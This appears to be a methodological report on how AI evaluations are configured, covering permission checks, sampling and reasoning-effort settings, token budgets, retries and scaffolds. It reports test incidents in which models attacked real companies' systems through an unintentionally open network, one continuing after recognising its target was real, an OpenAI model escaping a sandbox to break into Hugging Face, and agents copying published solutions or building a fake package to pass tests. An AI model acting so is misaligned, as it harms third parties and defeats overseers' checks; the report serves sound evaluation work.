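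Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew this, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also says that internet access "was unintentionally made available". Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, but doesn't say which of them was supposed to block the connection.

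The stated permission was therefore wrong, and nothing enforced it. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in and out of scope.

The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified all three on July 24. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything. Waiting for a model to visibly misbehave is evidently a slow way to discover an open connection. An engineer could have found this one before the first run by trying to load an ordinary website from the test machine.

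Anyone judging the models' behaviour also needs to know what Anthropic had told the models. Network logs alone would show an AI system attacking a company, but not that the developer's prompt had given the model a false reason to think the company wasn't real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend).

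The false prompt doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but this didn't lead it to stop the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. Anthropic says the model's behaviour fell short of ideal whatever it believed. An internal research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real. The three models faced different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the same kind of configuration error can have different consequences with different models.

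Anthropic later widened its search, which The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts at 481 million transcripts. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic put the total at four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. That total excludes a separate incident that the UK's AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to transcripts for an independent investigation.

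Google had a similar problem in May, when its Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one fictional company in the test had the same name as a real one. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, nobody had intended Gemini to have internet access. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model believed the three websites were within the scope of the test. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases and caused no harm. Irregular blamed the same testing issue that had affected other developers and said it had notified them in late July, about two months after the Gemini incidents.

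Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator caused an incident with its Muse Spark model, according to the legal technology group EDRM (2026), which adds a caveat about sourcing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Irregular as the evaluator in that case and in others involving Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases share an evaluator, so they are weak evidence about how often other evaluators make such mistakes, but they do show that one evaluator's error can affect several developers' tests.

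Some coverage described the models as escaping, including Moon (2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, which nevertheless attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. Irregular told Semafor that the incident wasn't a "sandbox escape". Going by the available accounts of the Anthropic and Google cases, Irregular is right, because the models used a connection that was already open. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, since the developer needs a stronger barrier if a model broke through a working one, but if the barrier was missing, somebody needed to check that it was there.

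### Testing a disclosed permission list

If Anthropic and Irregular had written down the permissions for these tests in advance, they would presumably have listed "no internet access", because both companies mistakenly believed this was true. An evaluator who receives a permission list should therefore treat it as a set of claims to test.

The evaluator could use the same machine, account and credential as the payroll agent to try to reach a harmless outside website, save a file in a practice repository and open a dummy salary record. If the list forbids these actions, each attempt should fail. The evaluator should also check that permitted actions work, since a broken tool could make the model look less capable than it is. They would need to repeat these checks whenever the operator adds a server or issues a new credential.

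The evaluator's own environment needs the same scrutiny, though discussions of disclosure usually concern what developers should tell evaluators. In these incidents, Irregular supplied the test environment and Anthropic wrote a prompt that described it incorrectly. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Either company could have checked the routes if it had access to the machines.

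Even a careful check covers only the routes the evaluator thinks to try. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A simple connection test beforehand might well have indicated that the network was closed. With models this capable, evaluators also have to monitor connections during the run and be able to stop it.

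## Inference-time settings and resource limits

Two evaluators can give the same model the same system prompt, tools and permissions and still get different scores. One may have let the model reason for longer, process more text or try again after failing. These settings and limits are easy to leave out of a report, but they can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

### Temperature

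At every step the model gives each possible next token a numerical score. Software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers all possible tokens. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be:

| Token's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
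|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between token scores before the formula converts them to probabilities, so the highest-scoring token becomes more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the highest-scoring token instead.

Two related settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, a top_p of 0.9 would remove the third token, because the first two add up to 0.91.

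Many reasoning models no longer let users change sampling settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top_p and top_k as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7. It warns that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 that include these settings still succeed, but the values have no effect. An evaluator could therefore report a temperature of 0 that the model never used. A user-made table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning effort is "none".

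Even where temperature 0 works, it doesn't make an agent's results repeatable. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Scores based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. A two-point difference between single-run scores may therefore be due to chance.

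### Reasoning effort

The reasoning effort setting now controls much of what users once controlled by setting a fixed number of thinking tokens. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, Claude Opus 4.7 rejects requests for a fixed thinking budget and determines whether and how much to think, guided by the effort level. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* adds that operators can turn thinking off completely on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

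OpenAI lists seven reasoning levels for its interface (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), and not every model supports all of them. OpenAI gives medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, while AWS gives high as the default for Claude. Two evaluators who both report "default settings" may therefore have used different levels, and "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies. Defaults can also change from one model to the next, as a developer complains in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, another OpenAI forum thread.

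ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model at six effort levels. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The scores and total costs below come from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models.

| Effort | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
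| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The model did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and the highest effort setting cost the least. That may be because a model that plans more wastes fewer moves, though ARC Prize doesn't test this. In a second scaffold, which carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% across the same six effort levels. The effect of effort therefore depends heavily on the rest of the configuration.

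Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* compares effort settings for GPT-5.6 Sol using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The model's score rose from 51 at low effort to 61 at max, while the estimated cost per task rose from $0.18 to $0.95. But FutureSearch, which tests models on research tasks, found that higher effort gave worse results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An evaluator looking for a model's strongest performance should therefore test several effort levels rather than assume the highest is best.

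A setting's name may also hide a change in the scaffold. For example, OpenAI's "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 coordinates four agents in parallel by default, so an evaluator who tested one agent at max effort would not have tested what a customer gets by choosing ultra.

### Token budgets

A token budget usually covers both what the model reads and what it writes. The total grows quickly because the scaffold sends the whole record back on every round. An agent that works for 200 rounds with a record averaging 50,000 tokens uses about 10 million tokens.

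OpenAI cites a result from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into through a long series of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% is the largest gain, not the average. OpenAI doesn't name the model or say whether the figure is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. On a range with 32 steps, a relative gain of 59% would take a model from 10 steps to about 16, while a gain of 59 percentage points would take it from 10 to about 29.

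AISI has published more precise figures for shorter cyber tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds three points, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 80 million tokens adds nine points, and each run can use up to eight times as many tokens.

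A tight token budget limits performance most on the longest tasks, which generally need the most tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one of the institute's cyber ranges would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, estimated progress was also about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

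Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used the same scaffold throughout, with compaction for long runs, and compared budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
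|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The programming gains are small partly because published tests already use large budgets. When AISI started at 1 million tokens instead and raised the budget to 10 million, performance on the two programming benchmarks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within a budget of only 16,000 tokens.

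An evaluator can check whether a budget was large enough by plotting the score against tokens used. METR (2026) considers a single score sufficient for most purposes if the curve levels off early, but less useful if scores keep rising at high budgets. Evaluators have a reason to keep budgets low when they compare models, because several models may score near the maximum when budgets are large. But someone who reads the result as an estimate of danger needs to know that the evaluator stopped the run early.

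### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 3% chance of succeeding per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 26% in 10 attempts and 95% in 100. A success rate that looks negligible in a report may therefore not deter an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

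Repeated attempts are often not independent, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of solving each task in half of a set and no chance on the rest, for an average of 3%. After 100 attempts at each task, it will have solved about 50% of the set, not the 95% expected if every task had a 3% chance. Even on a single task, a model that misunderstands the problem may repeat the same wrong approach every time. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run and had to add a check that ended the run when a model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

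Retries also help only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker trying to break into a server knows immediately whether an attempt worked, but someone with 100 different answers to a question about a pathogen may have no safe or cheap way to find the correct one. Another model can help choose if its judgements are good enough. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) show mathematically that selecting answers by a judge's score helps when higher scores tend to go with smaller errors.

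McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by 9.3 points when it didn't. Both figures count a question as solved if any submission was right, so even the smaller one is generous. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An evaluator therefore has to report how many attempts the model had, what it learned after each one and which answer counted.

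The token budget for each attempt matters too, since an evaluator can use the same total for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the total across runs worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks where the model has to build on earlier steps, such as repairing software.

Irregular has proposed combining budget and success rate into the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. At that price, a 3% success rate would mean about $333 per success, which many criminals could afford. The cost per success is usually high when the budget is very small, because almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

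### Hosts and hardware

Customers can often reach the same model through several hosts (companies that run the model or pass requests to it), which may treat the same setting differently. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its main reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a second setting did control effort. An evaluator who used the main setting to request maximum effort would have tested some other level without any warning. Doubleword's *Reasoning effort* describes a safer policy, in which the host rejects requests for effort levels the model doesn't support. These documents show that hosts can change a setting, but not how much scores differ between hosts.

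The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six resource limits, from strict enforcement of those recommendations to no limit, with nothing else changed. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

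The gain came from two effects. Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any task that exceeded its allocation, even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut that to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because the additional resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing many standard software packages, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

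The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving the agent five times as much memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match. It has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured this formally. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

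Infrastructure problems can change which tasks are included in a score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. The full score could differ by several points, depending on how the models would have done on the other 23.

### What an evaluator needs to know

Charnock and colleagues put inference-time settings in the middle of their three levels of disclosure, and the system prompt and list of tools in the lowest. An evaluator who received only the lowest level might know what a product's tools can do but not how long its model may spend using them. Withholding these settings seems a poor choice, because effort and budget can change a score considerably and many of the settings already appear in public documentation.

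The developer should give both the default and the maximum for each setting, because most customers use the default, while a determined attacker will look for the maximum. For resource limits, OpenAI recommends reporting turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. The developer should also report the memory and processing power available to the agent.

The evaluator also needs to know who can change each setting. If any paying customer can choose max effort, a test at medium effort may understate what customers can do. If only the developer's staff can exceed a 10-million-token budget, a test with 100 million tokens is better evidence about misuse by staff, or by someone who steals the model, than by ordinary customers.

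Finally, the developer should say whether the endpoint under test (the address that receives the evaluator's requests) uses the same settings as the product. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case in which they differed. ARC Prize's scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and use compaction, which condenses a long record. With those two settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, accepts general-purpose settings of this kind. He told The Decoder that differences between providers are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

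An evaluator can partly check these disclosures. Running the same few tasks at low and max effort should produce clearly different token counts. If it doesn't, the host may be ignoring the setting. Running the tasks through both the test endpoint and the public product might also show that their settings differ, though the evaluator would need several runs of each to separate a real difference from chance.

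## Scaffolding and its effect on measured performance

Retained reasoning and compaction, the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, are part of the scaffold. They determine how much of its earlier work the model can read before its next move. Scaffolds differ in many other ways, and researchers have begun running the same models in several scaffolds to measure which differences matter.

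### What each part does

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested what individual parts of a scaffold contribute. They built MH-Lab, a simple scaffold in which they could switch off compaction, planning or the direct listing of tools. They ran it with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B, on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores and resolving insurance denials in a browser. Scores run from 0 to 1.

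Prompt construction includes how the scaffold presents tools, and a poor choice can lower a capable model's score or make it use more tokens. Some scaffolds save space by hiding tools behind a search function. When MH-Lab did this, the models found the right tool and then called it by name, which the scaffold rejected because it required a generic command. This happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs on the calculation tasks. Qwen still got the same average score but used three times as many tokens, while GPT-OSS-120B's score fell in all four groups of tasks, though mostly by small amounts. Long tool lists can also reduce performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its performance from 80% to 100%.

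The action loop lets a model see the result of each action before choosing the next, but a loop can end too early or run on without producing an answer. A written plan keeps some models working longer. Without MH-Lab's planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's median run on the browser tasks fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen's browser score didn't change. Plans can also keep a model from changing course. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

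Compaction summarizes a long record so that it fits in the model's context window, the maximum text it can read at once. When Wang and colleagues limited each request to about 65,000 tokens and switched compaction off, the record outgrew the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 browser runs, and Qwen's average score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the scaffold used compaction, and warns that testing without it would understate what some models can do. But a summary may leave out a detail the model needs later, such as a password it found near the start. Compaction makes no difference on tasks that never fill the window. When Wang and colleagues tested five existing scaffolds with the models' full windows, the scaffolds compacted the record in only 2% to 5% of runs.

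Error handling lets the model try again after a failed step, but it can also lead the model to keep attempting repairs that don't work. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results from a paper's code and data. In 14 of them, the agent kept trying unsuccessful fixes until it ran out of time. Eight of these 14 failures occurred in a single scaffold, OpenCode.

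A scaffold can also check an answer before accepting it. In ZeroClaw, one of the five scaffolds that Wang and colleagues tested, a check at submission raised Qwen's score on questions about long patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving a programming task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of the run held constant. However, tasks that are easy to test may also be easier to solve. A faulty check can approve a wrong answer or send the model back to change a correct one.

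Some scaffolds divide work among several agents, each with its own record, so that one can search files while another edits them. This saves space in the main agent's record, but the agents may duplicate work or fail to pass on something important. Nadgir and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in Codex on 39 corrected CORE-Bench tasks. It solved 94.9% without subagents and between 92.3% and 97.4% when the limit was one, three, six or nine subagents at once, a range of two tasks. There was little room for improvement, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit on harder work.

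A scaffold can also filter or block outside content before the model reads it. This reduces the risk of prompt injection and, in a test, stops the model from looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied published solutions from GitHub. It had apparently solved 351 tasks, but only 237 of those results held up with GitHub blocked. When blocking the internet kept some agents from downloading a software package, they built a fake one that passed the tests. The researchers caught these fakes by applying each agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and testing again.

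### Retries over a long task

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the scaffold detects every failed step and lets the model retry it once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of completing the task rises to 0.9975^20, or about 95%, with no change to the model.

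Real scaffolds miss some failures, and models often repeat their mistakes. A more general formula allows for both:

P = [p + (1 − p) × d × r]^n

Here p is the chance that the first attempt at a step succeeds, d is the share of failures the scaffold detects, r is the chance that a retry works, and n is the number of steps. With p at 95% and n at 20, the results are:

| Failures detected (d) | Retries that work (r) | Chance of completing the task |
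|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 36% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 47% |

False alarms also reduce the chance of success. If the scaffold catches every failure but rejects 10% of correct steps, and accepts whatever the retry produces, that chance falls from 95% to 86%.

The formula also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If every failure instead came from a file missing in 5% of runs, those runs would fail at every step and the rest would never fail. Then 95% of runs would succeed without retries, and retrying would not raise that rate.

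A retry also works only if the earlier attempt did nothing irreversible, such as sending an email. METR saw a milder version of this problem in a task that limited the number of queries. In several runs, Opus 4.5 wasted most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra's effort levels on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, it also compared two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

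The Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It uses compaction and preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests in a form ARC Prize can't read.

The Standard harness scored best at max reasoning effort, and the Provider Adapter scored best at high. With both at max, the Provider Adapter scored 98.6%, about 36 points above the Standard harness. With reasoning effort set to none, it led by more than 61 points.

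ARC Prize changed how it handled reasoning and long conversations at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Performance also improved in the runs with no reasoning effort. If Astra did no private reasoning in those runs, there was none to preserve, so the gain must have come from keeping more of the conversation itself.

OpenAI's earlier investigation of GPT-5.6 Sol explains why memory matters so much in these games. With the generic scaffold, Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh before each move. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the scaffold also put Sol in a situation unlike its training.

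The better scores didn't require more computation. Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens with retained reasoning and compaction. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The news site The Next Web points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. In the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement is still very large, but the other 37 points in the mixed comparison came from changing the scaffold.

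### The CORE-Bench comparison

The ARC-AGI-3 result concerns one model on one benchmark. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project hosted at Princeton University, set out to compare many models in shared scaffolds. Such comparisons were rare when it began. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that only two of the benchmarks it considered had ever tested four or more of its listed models in the same scaffold.

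HAL's standard scaffold for CORE-Bench was called CORE-Agent. In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. The team checked his results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It gave scores for four models in both scaffolds:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
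|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The Opus 4.5 run in Claude Code also cost less, about $87 against $169, according to HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. But each of these scores comes from a single run on 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's worse result in Claude Code is a difference of only four tasks. HAL suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. It didn't test either explanation.

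HAL then raised the 78% to 95% by accepting eight answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and dropping a task that was no longer possible. These changes did not involve the scaffold, so the fair comparison is between 78% and 42%.

Even the 36-point gap may not be stable. On Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version of the benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks out of 39. The comparison isn't exact, because they changed many tasks and used extended thinking only in Claude Code. But anyone who cites the near-doubling as the typical effect of a better scaffold should also cite this result.

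On the corrected benchmark, the scaffold's effect depended strongly on the model. CORE-Agent produced both the best result, with Opus 4.6 solving every task, and the worst, with GPT-5.4 solving 51.3%. In Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% at the same reasoning effort. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was far less capable than Opus 4.6, even though each could solve nearly all the tasks in a suitable scaffold.

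### Varying the model and the scaffold separately

Wang and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of the recent comparisons. They tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, running every combination three times on all 107 medical tasks, for a total of 8,025 runs. Every run had the same hardware setup and one-hour time limit.

Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of the variation in average scores to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between the two, and 18% to chance differences between repeated runs. The scaffold mattered most for questions about long patient histories, where it and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variation. No scaffold was best for every model, and only two of the 20 leads they examined were clearly larger than chance would explain.

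Much of the difference came from whether a run produced an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs ending in an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds for the same model. On questions answered under every scaffold, average scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. An evaluator who counted missing answers as a lack of medical knowledge would have misread the result.

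Dan and colleagues found a much smaller effect in programming. They ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with similar success rates.

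The 0.3% and 12% figures are shares of different totals, which makes the two studies look further apart than they are. Dan and colleagues analysed individual runs, so their total includes differences in difficulty between tasks (32%) and variation between individual runs (65%). Wang and colleagues analysed averages over whole sets of tasks, which removes the differences between tasks and shrinks the variation between runs. Leaving out both sources of variation, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about 20% of the remainder in Dan's study and 29% in Wang's. This rough calculation suggests that the scaffold's importance relative to the model was similar in the two studies. Its absolute effect was small in the programming study largely because two of the three models solved nearly everything.

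Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether a benchmark that ranks models in particular scaffolds also ranks the models themselves. They analysed results from 22 benchmarks, including nine from HAL. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a ranking is more likely to hold under new conditions. On the HAL benchmarks, rankings of model-scaffold pairs had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone.

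More tasks can't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches:

V_M / (V_M + V_MS / k)

V_M is the variance between models in their average performance across scaffolds, V_MS is the variance that arises because some models work better with some scaffolds than others, and k is the number of scaffolds tested. If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold or 0.75 with three, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that HAL ran with two scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. With so few scaffolds per benchmark, the estimates have wide margins of error.

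Changing the scaffold can also change which tasks a system solves without changing its overall score much. For example, a model might solve half of a set of cyberattack tasks with one scaffold and a different half with another. An evaluator who tested only one scaffold would miss some of the attacks the model can carry out.

Other reports of large effects rest on weaker evidence. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public entries on a SWE-bench leaderboard and found that scores had a median range of 15.6 points across scaffolds for the same model, and 12.0 points across models for the same scaffold. But different teams built those entries with different amounts of effort, and repeat entries with the same named model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) was better controlled, changing only the scaffold on a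 customer-service test. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67%, but the test had only 15 tasks with one attempt at each, so the gap was four tasks.

### When a simple scaffold is enough

Early work on coding agents gave researchers good reason to build elaborate scaffolds. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, which gave models an interface designed for software work. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent as evidence that a scaffold changes what a fixed model can do. Members of the same team later released mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. Dan and colleagues found that mini-swe-agent did about as well as OpenCode, which adds special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

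METR tested whether its general-purpose scaffolds were understating what models could do. It usually runs models in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, or in Triframe, in which one subagent gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Claude Code and Codex have much more detailed prompts, and their developers have optimised them for their own models.

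METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5's in Triframe and Codex. It then resampled the results to see how often the commercial scaffold produced the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the Claude Code result, because raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR's more plausible explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests run without human help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. METR concedes that its adaptations of both products were rough, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better there.

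HAL found that Opus 4.5 scored much higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, while METR found no gain from Claude Code over a simple loop. The two used different tasks. CORE-Agent may also have suited Opus 4.5 badly, whereas METR's loop seems to have worked well. Replacing a scaffold that hinders the model can raise scores a great deal, but adding features to one that already works may not.

### Where to expect a large effect

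The scaffold affects performance more on long tasks because errors accumulate. In the retry example, perfect error detection and one retry per step raised the chance of completing 20 steps by 59 points. For a three-step task, the same retries would raise it from 86% to 99%, a gain of 13 points.

The effect should also be large when the task produces more text than the model can read at once. Wang and colleagues saw this when they limited each request to 65,000 tokens. Dan and colleagues gave their models a window of 1 million tokens, so there was much less need for compaction.

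Retries and checks within a run, like repeated attempts at a whole task, help most when success is easy to recognise, for example when a program has tests to pass.

The scaffold should matter less when a task is short, fits easily in the context window or is easy enough that most models solve it. But task length alone isn't a reliable guide, because METR's test suite includes long tasks and the scaffolds METR compared still gave similar results. All of those scaffolds let the model act repeatedly and learn from what happened, so an evaluator should ask whether two scaffolds differ in something the task requires, rather than which is more elaborate.

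### What an evaluator can do with the design

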